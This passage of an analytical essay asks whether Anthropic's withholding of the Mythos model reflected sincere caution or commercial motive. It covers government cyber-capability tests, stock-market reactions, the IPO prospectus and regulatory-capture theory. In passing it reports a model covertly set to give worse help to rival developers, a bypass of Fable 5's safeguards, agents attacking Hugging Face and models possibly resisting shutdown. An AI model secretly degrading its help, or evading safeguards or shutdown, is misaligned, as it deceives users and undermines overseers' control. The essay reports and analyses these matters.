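These figures answer part of Khlaaf's objection. About 1,590 of the checked reports described real flaws, far more than a worthless tool would produce. But Ottenheimer is right that the 90.6 per cent applies only to checked reports. If Anthropic sent the most convincing reports to be checked first, a larger share of the rest will be wrong. The claim of thousands of severe flaws still depended partly on the model's own ratings. The 75 patches are weaker evidence of whether the flaws are real, because software makers need time to fix them. The figures also don't include the comparison with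 older tools.

Other sceptics accepted that the model could find flaws but doubted that this made the world much more dangerous. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) observes that people already used AI to hunt for vulnerabilities before Mythos. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters that attackers had become very good without AI and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, recalled the warnings in 1995 about a network-scanning program called SATAN. One critic had likened its release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses, but the predicted disaster never came. As Ingram replied, modern AI differs greatly from a scanning program of 1995, and a tool that finds flaws a thousand times faster makes it worth looking for flaws that nobody would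 have bothered with before.

### What independent testers found

Khlaaf was right that most experts could not examine Mythos Preview, but the British government's AI Security Institute could. It had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

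The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. But its score on the easier "apprentice" tasks, more than 85 per cent, was broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

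The larger difference was in long attacks. The Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

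The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A competitor caught up within weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) pointed to the Institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and Willison noted that it was already on general sale. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

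The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the Institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The newer version may have been better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. If the nine successes on The Last Ones had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, one model would have led the other by three or more about 37 per cent of the time.

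The Institute's shorter exercises did not distinguish the two models either, because both scored near the maximum. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text each model could process. In February the Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models did much better than that trend predicted.

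### Whether the capability was real

Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the models before it. Anthropic's tests, the British tests and the checked sample of flaws all support this, and the British testers did not rely on Anthropic's measurements. A critic who thought Anthropic had passed off an ordinary model as dangerous was mistaken.

The strongest claims about the danger have less support. Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give any attacker zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. The British tests did not examine that claim, because they used artificial networks full of known weaknesses. Mythos also did not stay unusual for long, as OpenAI put the comparable GPT-5.5 on general sale in April. If that release caused no chaos, Mythos may have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, although OpenAI's safeguards may also have helped. Anthropic can't have known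 on 7 April how that release would turn out, so the outcome is poor evidence of whether its fears were sincere.

Confirming the capability helps Anthropic's reputation less than refuting it would have hurt it. Suppose an observer initially sees a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic withheld the model out of sincere caution and a 60 per cent chance that it did so as advertising. He expects a sincere developer's claims to prove true 95 per cent of the time and an advertiser's 50 per cent of the time. If testers confirm the claims, the probability he assigns to sincere caution rises to 56 per cent (0.38 ÷ 0.68). If testers had refuted the claims, that probability would have fallen to 6 per cent.

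### Fable 5 and the commercial motive

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. If someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking or another risky subject, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model produces.

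Anthropic had already written in April's system card that it planned to block dangerous uses in later models that it released to everyone, and Fable 5 followed that plan. To a cynic, the release of Fable 5 may look like the end of an advertising campaign, but it would be good evidence of advertising only if Anthropic had sold the same hacking abilities without safeguards, or with safeguards it knew wouldn't work.

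Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, sympathised with the cynics but thought the cautious release was justified. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he wrote that Fable 5 made competing models feel "small and dumb", and that he could believe Mythos was better at finding and exploiting flaws. He also found that Anthropic's safety measures kept turning out to be good for its business. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from companies it had promised no retention. It said it needed the data to detect misuse and would not train on it. Thompson pointed out that nothing guaranteed this policy would last and the data would be very valuable for training.

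His clearest example concerned competitors. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to secretly give worse help to anyone building a frontier language model. It said other developers might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It estimated the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of use, and it dropped the secrecy after researchers protested. A wish to hold competitors back explains both the worse help and the secrecy. A fear of reckless competitors could also explain the worse help, but it explains the secrecy less well, except that a visible refusal is easier to work around.

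Thompson nevertheless thought that Anthropic believed its own warnings. In his view, the company is convinced that only it takes superintelligence seriously enough, so it sincerely sees measures that increase its power as safety measures. He both respected and feared how well this worked, because people convinced of their good intentions can excuse a great deal. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether Anthropic's real reason was safety or business, since the company would rarely see a difference between the two.

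The cost of the delay would be better evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic knows it. An April column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series put the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion. At that rate it would earn about $5.2 billion in nine weeks. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised revenue by 5 per cent, Anthropic gave up about $260 million. The true figure could be much lower, because many customers were already buying its other models and it may have lacked the computers to serve Mythos to everyone. Outsiders don't know what the publicity was worth either, so they can't say whether Anthropic gained more than it lost.

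The evidence therefore supports the view that the danger was real and that Anthropic benefited commercially, but it does not settle whether Anthropic would have held the model back without that benefit. Its silence about Claude in 2022 is some evidence that it might have, although it was then a much smaller company with no chatbot business to protect. Critics who call the announcement advertising are right that it helped Anthropic sell its products, but they misread it if they infer from this that the company did not believe its own warning.

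### How governments responded

Officials could act on Anthropic's warning without first settling its motives. The US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called bankers to an emergency meeting, and regulators in Canada and Britain held similar ones. Ingram took this as a sign that the claims had some substance. It is only a weak sign, because the officials may have been reacting to the announcement itself. Anthropic's engineers also reportedly helped the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If so, that is better evidence, because an agency that uses a model can see whether it works.

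On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on screening new AI models before release, though his administration had mostly opposed regulating AI until then. The order created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity to coordinate federal tests of selected models for up to 30 days. Chatham House describes participation as voluntary and reports that lobbying had cut the testing period from 90 days.

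The Stimson Center says Mythos prompted this change, but adds that the change followed a public clash over the military's use of Claude. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court. Officials who wanted power over Anthropic had a reason to support screening regardless of what Mythos could do. But a voluntary scheme open to every developer would have been a weak way to punish one of them. By June officials also knew that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so the case for screening no longer depended on Anthropic's claims. The announcement was probably one cause of the order, but there is no evidence that it was the only cause or a necessary one.

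The dispute makes the government's next steps even harder to interpret. On 5 June the government directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how it uses their products. Some experts saw this as a response to Anthropic's court case. On 12 June Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the White House that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government then barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not comply without switching both models off for everyone.

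Anthropic now played the danger down, saying that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Thompson wrote that cynics would feel vindicated to see Anthropic fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic's position was consistent if the safeguards on Fable 5 removed most of the danger it had described in April. But it also had a product to get back on sale, and a company with that interest would have made the same argument whether or not it was true.

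The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on general sale the next day. By then OpenAI was also limiting access to its latest models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of trusted partners. The government had reportedly asked for this limit, so it is poor evidence of OpenAI's own caution, though it looked much like the arrangement Altman had mocked.

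## How investors price caution

Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic made or lost money by withholding Mythos Preview. Share prices seem to help show what caution costs, because investors who misjudge it lose money. But they need not reflect whether a developer is sincere, because investors only have to predict its profits, and they can do that well while being wrong about its motives or having no opinion on them.

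### Three inferences from one delay

A hypothetical developer will be worth $100 billion if it avoids a disaster, such as an accident followed by ruinous lawsuits, and nothing if it doesn't. Investors put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent, so they value the developer at 0.9 × $100 billion = $90 billion. It then announces that its next model will be six months late. Investors may infer that it will sell less, that the model has a worse problem than they knew, or that a disaster has become less likely.

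| What investors infer | Value without a disaster ($bn) | Chance of a disaster | Value of the developer ($bn) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower revenue | 96 | 10% | 86.4 | −4.0% |
| A worse hidden problem | 100 | 20% | 80.0 | −11.1% |
| Lower risk | 100 | 4% | 96.0 | +6.7% |
| All three | 96 | 8% | 88.3 | −1.9% |

In the last row, investors conclude that the danger was already 20 per cent before the delay and that the delay will cut it to 8 per cent. The price falls by 1.9 per cent because the delay revealed the problem. Shareholders are still better off, because a developer with that problem would be worth only $80 billion if it had not delayed. An executive who looked only at the price might conclude that investors punish caution, and conceal the next problem.

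Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much damage a disaster does to other people. If a disaster would cost shareholders $100 billion and everyone else $1,000 billion, cutting its probability by six percentage points is worth $6 billion to shareholders and $60 billion to everyone else. Shareholders would therefore object to a delay that achieved this but cost them $10 billion, even though society would gain from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a related gap when one company supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier may spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because its customers keep part of the gain. Competition generally pushes the customers to spend more than the profit-maximising amount. The paper covers everyday errors such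 as bad legal advice and leaves out catastrophes, where the gap is probably larger.

A developer's price can even fall because investors believe it is sincere. Investors who think the delay is a publicity stunt will expect the next model on time, but those who think the developer means it may expect two more delays costing $4 billion each. That would reduce its value to 0.9 × 88 = $79.2 billion, unless the delays also made it safer. Similarly, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

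### Event studies of recalls and good deeds

To find out how investors responded to an announcement, economists use event studies. From past prices they estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and then they calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (a + s × market return),

where s is how strongly the share usually follows the market and a is its average drift. The part in brackets is the predicted return. If s is 1.5, a is zero and the market falls by 2 per cent, the predicted return is −3 per cent. A share that falls by 5 per cent that day has an abnormal return of −2 per cent. That would be remarkable for a share that seldom strays half a per cent from its prediction, but not for one that strays by 3 per cent most days, so researchers usually average over many similar events.

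Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, applied this method to recalls overseen by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission between 1996 and 2007. Companies that responded proactively to complaints lost more value than companies that were more passive, regardless of firm and product characteristics. They suggest that investors took swift action as a sign that the company expected heavy losses and had no choice. This is the second inference in the table, and investors would be right to sell on it if companies move fastest when they privately know that a fault is serious.

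Philipp Krüger's *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (2015) covers more than 2,000 pieces of news about the social responsibility of American companies between 2001 and 2007. Share prices fell sharply after bad news and slightly after good news. Investors welcomed good news from companies with a history of treating workers, customers or neighbours badly, but disliked it when managers seemed likely to be spending shareholders' money for their own benefit.

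Both results suggest that investors will do little to reward a developer for acting early, but AI differs in ways that could change their reaction. Investors can estimate the cost of replacing a recalled product that is already in people's homes, but a delayed AI model has not been sold to anyone, and nobody knows how likely the feared accident is. The announcement of Mythos Preview also suggested that Anthropic's model was unusually powerful, which a toy recall does not do for a toy. Finally, both studies average over many events at many companies, whereas AI developers have announced only a few major delays, mostly when their shares were not publicly traded.

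### The first trading day after the essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday, so investors could not trade stocks in response until Monday, 14 September. Many early reports used pre-market or midday prices, and most losses were smaller by the close. For example, IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reported that Nasdaq 100 futures had fallen by as much as 1.8 per cent before the American market opened.

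| | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −13.2% | −10.7% |
| Marvell | −9.5% | −7.3% |
| Intel | −8% | −5.6% |
| AMD | −6.5% | −4.4% |
| Broadcom | −5% | −4.8% |
| Nvidia | −4.3% | −3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.7% | −0.6% |

The American lows come from Mint's *US market crash*, and the closing figures come from a Korean market report, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026). Mint also covered SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, but the headline of that article, *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*, gives a bigger fall than the prices in the article support.

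Shares in memory-chip makers also fell. SK Hynix closed down 6.4 per cent and Samsung 4 per cent, according to Lara's *Bolsas da Ásia fecham majoritariamente em queda com tecnologia* (2026). South Korea's main index lost 3.3 per cent, about as much as it had gained the week before. In Japan, the Nikkei closed down 0.8 per cent after briefly falling about 2 per cent, but the broader Topix index rose, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026).

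The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks American-listed chip companies, fell 5.9 per cent on its worst day since July. But Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, a Wall Street Journal story, also reported gains of at least 2 per cent for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which are major buyers of those chips. The security company CrowdStrike rose 14 per cent. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* noted that software companies such as ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rallied too, after falling in earlier sessions on fears that AI would hurt their profits.

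Amodei's essay coincided with other market news. The interest rate on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2023, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that Wednesday, and oil prices rose after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline. Higher interest rates make data centres more expensive to finance, so they could have hurt chipmakers even without the essay.

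Analysts cited by Xinhua attributed the fall in SoftBank's shares to OpenAI's postponed listing. Sam Altman had told Fortune, in an interview published on the same Saturday as the essay, that OpenAI would not go public that year because, with everything happening around safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment". SoftBank expected to have put nearly $65 billion into OpenAI by October and had arranged a $10 billion loan linked to its stake. Yugo Tsuboi of Daiwa Securities, quoted by Mint, pointed to a worry that OpenAI might be worth less than people had thought. Some investors evidently suspected that the delay reflected weakness rather than caution, but SoftBank would have to wait longer for its money in either case.

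### What suppliers' shares can reveal

Several analysts considered the falls an overreaction. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposed slowdown to a car slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195, and said competition and the race with China would keep the companies from slowing much, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, said the debate had not changed his view of long-term demand at all, though he sells the chips in question. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth told the Wall Street Journal that some chip shares had tripled that year and that the weekend had given investors a good reason to sell a few.

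Others took the essay more seriously, but as news about spending. The Dow Jones market report *MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer* recorded that Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB said it could signal the end of rapid growth in computing investment, and that Deutsche Bank called this the key question for markets. In the CBS News report *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, Adam Crisafulli of Vital Knowledge said the companies supplying AI's "pick and shovel" were getting hit hardest.

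None of these analysts had to judge whether Amodei meant what he wrote. If a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by a fifth, its 3.4 per cent fall corresponds to a rise of 17 percentage points in the probability of a slowdown. Nvidia would lose the same orders whether Amodei wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to keep his competitors behind him. If investors were certain that he was sincere but thought the other companies would ignore him, Nvidia's shares would not have moved. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the investor Gavin Baker had publicly said that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for his business in the long run. Agreeing with both statements would not be enough for a trader to decide whether to buy Nvidia.

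The gains are also a poor guide to what investors thought of the developers' motives. Alphabet's and Meta's shares both rose, although the head of Alphabet's Google DeepMind had supported the call to slow down and Meta's head opposed it. Investors may have expected both companies to save money on chips. A slowdown would also give software companies more time before AI competed with them. CrowdStrike's rise comes closest to showing that investors believed the warning, since more dangerous AI means more demand for security. But they could have learned about that danger from the attack on Hugging Face without trusting Amodei.

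An event study would need to account for AI companies making up much of the market. If the essay pushed down the whole S&P 500, subtracting the market's return would remove part of the effect being measured. The researcher would need a benchmark of companies that have little connection to AI but usually respond to interest rates and oil as the chipmakers do. Comparing suppliers that depend heavily on AI developers with suppliers that don't would also help. Thirty chip companies that fell together on one Monday amount to little more than one observation, so the study would need to include other calls for a slowdown, preferably on days when no major developer postponed its listing. Even then, it would measure expected spending rather than investors' view of Anthropic, which would require the price of Anthropic itself.

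### Whether prices recovered

Intel's shares had more than recovered by Thursday, reaching their highest price in over two months, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. AMD's set a record high before the end of the month. The analyst Gil Luria attributed the recovery mainly to cheaper oil and falling bond yields. Kurschat (2026), in *Chip-Rally nimmt Fahrt auf*, agreed that it was mostly a response to interest rates and thought that new warnings from the industry could reverse it. But if interest rates explain the recovery, they may also explain part of Monday's fall.

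On 28 September, new safety news came in reports that OpenAI had shelved a model. Intel fell by more than 5 per cent that day and AMD by almost 4. But NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%* attributed the falls to high valuations and profit-taking after a strong week, with bond yields and oil as background factors, and did not mention OpenAI.

Larger falls followed that had even less to do with safety. The chip index lost 15.7 per cent over eight sessions up to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* attributed the selloff to inflation and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. In early November the index fell a further 12.25 per cent two days after excellent chip sales figures, as EconoTimes' *September Chip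 Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reported. Because prices swung so much, they cannot show whether investors later came to agree with Amodei. The fall on 14 September was large for one day, but nothing in the following weeks suggests that investors formed a lasting expectation that developers would buy fewer chips.

### The charge that caution sells shares

Many critics assumed that the essay was good for business, although chip shares implied the opposite. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing a "ninja move", meaning that it could be a commercial strategy as well as a safety effort. Olson described the confusion caused when a company warns of catastrophe while preparing to raise perhaps $100 billion.

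Anthropic announced its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), more than three months before Amodei's essay, so he knew when he wrote it that he might soon be selling shares. This gave him a motive to raise their price, but it is not obvious that the essay would do so. It frightened investors in AI companies a few weeks before he needed their money. OpenAI, which also supported pacing, gave safety as a reason to postpone its own listing. If alarm reliably helped companies sell shares, OpenAI would have had a reason to list that September instead of waiting. Altman may have had other reasons to wait, since OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face and new shareholders would have asked about it.

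Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down or improve too quickly for it to test and safeguard them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the list also covers Amodei's reputation. Anthropic also told investors that a serious accident at any developer could bring a public backlash and harsh rules for all of them, which limits how far one company's caution can protect its shareholders.

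The 93 pages of risks do not prove either sincerity or salesmanship. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that has warned shareholders about a danger is also harder to sue for hiding it, so an insincere developer would have published much the same list. The statements in a prospectus about a company's plans are more useful, because a company that misleads investors there can be liable for their losses, a risk its chief executive's essays do not normally carry.

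In discussing those plans, Anthropic sounded less alarmed than Amodei had in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic promises the embedded evaluators but says that slowing down has to happen across the industry. It also describes recursive self-improvement as central to its business and expects to lose to its rivals without it. In the essay, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down.

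The two documents do not contradict each other, because Amodei had never offered to slow down alone. They undermine the idea that Anthropic used fear to sell its shares, at least in the prospectus. Anthropic would have had little reason to tone down its talk of terrifying power if investors had wanted to hear it. The prospectus also weakens the charitable view that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, since a company willing to do that could have told its future shareholders so more plainly.

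Amodei came closer to doing that on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He set no minimum delay, so Anthropic could keep the promise without delaying any release if it became confident in its models quickly enough.

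New shareholders can't force him to hurry. The seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A trust elects four of the seven directors. This makes the promise more believable than one from a chief executive whom impatient shareholders could outvote, but it also means that the new shareholders could not hold him to it.

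Anthropic's spending commitments may limit Amodei more than its shareholders do. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Only about $70 billion of that is due within a year, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received roughly $79 billion from the share sale. Amodei was therefore right that the listing would make a pause easier to afford, at least for some months. But Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, so it can pay the remaining $825 billion only if its sales grow a great deal, and long delays would make that harder.

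Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 and closed just above $97, up 17 per cent on a day when American indexes reached seven-month lows. Investors were clearly willing to buy from a company that had called for a slowdown, but this doesn't show that the call attracted them, because nobody can observe what they would have paid if Anthropic had said nothing. The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' shares and options, well below the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. Anthropic and the other sellers also did not receive the first-day gain, and would have raised nearly $14 billion more if they had sold at the closing price.

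Now that Anthropic has a share price, outsiders can measure how the price moves the next time the company delays a model. The timing of a delay may also be informative, because most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the co-founders up to a year. Announcing a delay shortly before they were free to sell would mean accepting a personal loss if Anthropic's leaders expected it to lower the price, but they would stand to gain if they expected it to impress investors.

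## When support for rules is read as regulatory capture

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that harsh rules could hurt the company, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps asking governments for rules. Some critics see no contradiction, because they think the rules he wants would cost Anthropic a little and its competitors much more. They accuse him of regulatory capture.

### How a costly rule can pay

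Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a dominant firm may do better to raise its competitors' costs than to sell at a loss until they close. Selling at a loss is expensive for a firm with many customers, and it pays off only later, if at all. As soon as a competitor's costs rise, it sells less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market even if the competitor stays in business. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation as one way to raise competitors' costs, and note that a compulsory product standard may shut competitors out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

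A dominant firm profits from a rule that raises its rivals' costs when the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule about monitoring users adds $4 to small developers' cost of serving a million requests and $1 to a large developer's. If the small developers cut back enough for the price to rise by $2, the large developer earns $1 more per million requests. If customers could easily do without AI, the price would hardly rise and the large developer would earn less than before.

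An audit costs a developer about the same however many requests it serves. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, point out that earlier research concentrated on costs that grow with output. A fixed cost gives a developer that stays in business no reason to serve fewer customers, so it helps a large developer mainly by driving out small competitors or discouraging new ones.

Suppose an annual audit costs $20 million. A large developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, and ten small ones each have revenue of $40 million and a profit of $15 million. The audit costs the large developer 0.2 per cent of its revenue and each small one half. Each small developer would then lose $5 million a year, so it closes. If the large developer earns an extra $10 million from the customers of each, it gains $100 million and pays $20 million for its own audit. But if it had only one small competitor,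 it would gain $10 million, which is less than its audit costs. And if the law exempted small developers, the large one would pay for its audit and gain nothing. A critic who alleges capture therefore has to say which competitors the rule would hurt, and whether the large developer would gain more from their customers than it would spend on complying.

### Obeying a rule before it exists

A government may hesitate to impose a rule because it doesn't know how much compliance would cost. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a firm could exploit this. In the model, the government wants firms to use a clean technology only if it is cheap, and initially thinks it is probably expensive. The firms know the actual cost. One firm would profit from the rule either way, so the government can't rely on its word. But that firm can adopt the technology before it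 has to, which is a smaller sacrifice if the technology is cheap.

In one of his examples, a monopolist faces a possible competitor that can afford to enter the market only if there is no rule. The profits given here are his figures multiplied by 1,000. The monopolist earns 250 with the dirty technology. With the clean one it earns 191.4 if the technology is cheap and 140.6 if it is expensive. If the competitor enters, the monopolist's profit falls to 111.1.

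| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost by adopting it early | 58.6 | 109.4 |
| Later gain if the rule keeps the competitor out | 80.3 | 29.5 |
| How much the later period must count, relative to the first, for early adoption to pay | 0.73 | 3.71 |

If the later period lasts longer and so counts twice as much as the first, the monopolist adopts the technology early only when it is cheap. The government learns the technology's true cost from this choice and imposes a rule that benefits the public, even though the monopolist wanted only to keep out a competitor.

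If the later period counts five times as much as the earlier one, a monopolist with an expensive technology may also adopt it early. Suppose the government initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the technology is cheap and will impose the rule only if that chance reaches 50 per cent. A monopolist with an expensive technology then adopts it early a quarter of the time, so seeing early adoption raises the government's belief to 50 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.4). The government sometimes imposes the rule, and half the rules it imposes are mistakes.

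Denicolò gives two cases that fit his model. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol and asked California to base its new standard on it. The industry's association strongly opposed the new rules, and the industry became more concentrated after they took effect. In the mid-1980s DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and lobbied for tighter limits on the chemicals. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained a great deal of market power. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, so DuPont's profit was not a good argument against the limits.

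Anthropic's conduct resembles Arco's, since Anthropic voluntarily admitted outside evaluators and asked governments to make every other developer admit them too. But a sincere developer might do the same, and Anthropic may have no cost advantage over Google or OpenAI. Denicolò also discusses an older theory, in which firms exceed current standards to persuade the government that it needn't pass a law. Those firms would prefer no law, whereas the firm in his own model may lobby for one.

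### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how moral campaigners and profiteers can support the same rule. According to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Baptists supported restrictions on alcohol for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they profited when legal sellers had to close. A rule with both kinds of support is more likely to pass and to last. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes Yandle's observation that careful drafting can protect an industry from competition while citizens believe the rule serves only the public.

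The investor Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from startups as the bootleggers. The comparison helps explain who supports a law, but it can't show whether the law is good. Bootleggers' support for restricting alcohol didn't make alcohol any less harmful. Yandle himself called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

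Some critics think the two groups are one. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, also directs money to groups that campaign on AI safety. This is a conflict of interest. But someone who believed AI was dangerous might well invest in a developer they considered careful and also pay for campaigns, so Tallinn's donations don't show that he or the campaigners are insincere.

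The details of a bill may better show whether a supporter is a Baptist, who wants a rule that works, or a bootlegger, who wants one that hurts his competitors. Soon after Amodei's September essay, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the bill would override state safety laws without putting a very strong federal standard in their place. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the override should be narrow and that the company would revise the text. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without an override.

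Here Anthropic and a prominent "Baptist", someone who supports regulation on moral grounds, wanted different things. But a weak federal law would not have burdened Anthropic's competitors much, so the draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to raise their costs. The draft better fits the older theory that a company accepts a mild rule to avoid a harsher one. It also fits Cimino's explanation that Anthropic was looking for a bill that could pass.

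### The accusation and the replies

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Quartz's *Tensions brewing between Anthropic and Trump's White House* reports that Amodei had opposed a White House plan earlier that year to stop states from regulating AI, and that Congress had dropped the plan.

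Amodei answered a week later that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. The exemption is better evidence than the point about customers, because anyone can read it in the law. The startups that buy Anthropic's models are not the ones that compete with it, which weakens the point about customers.

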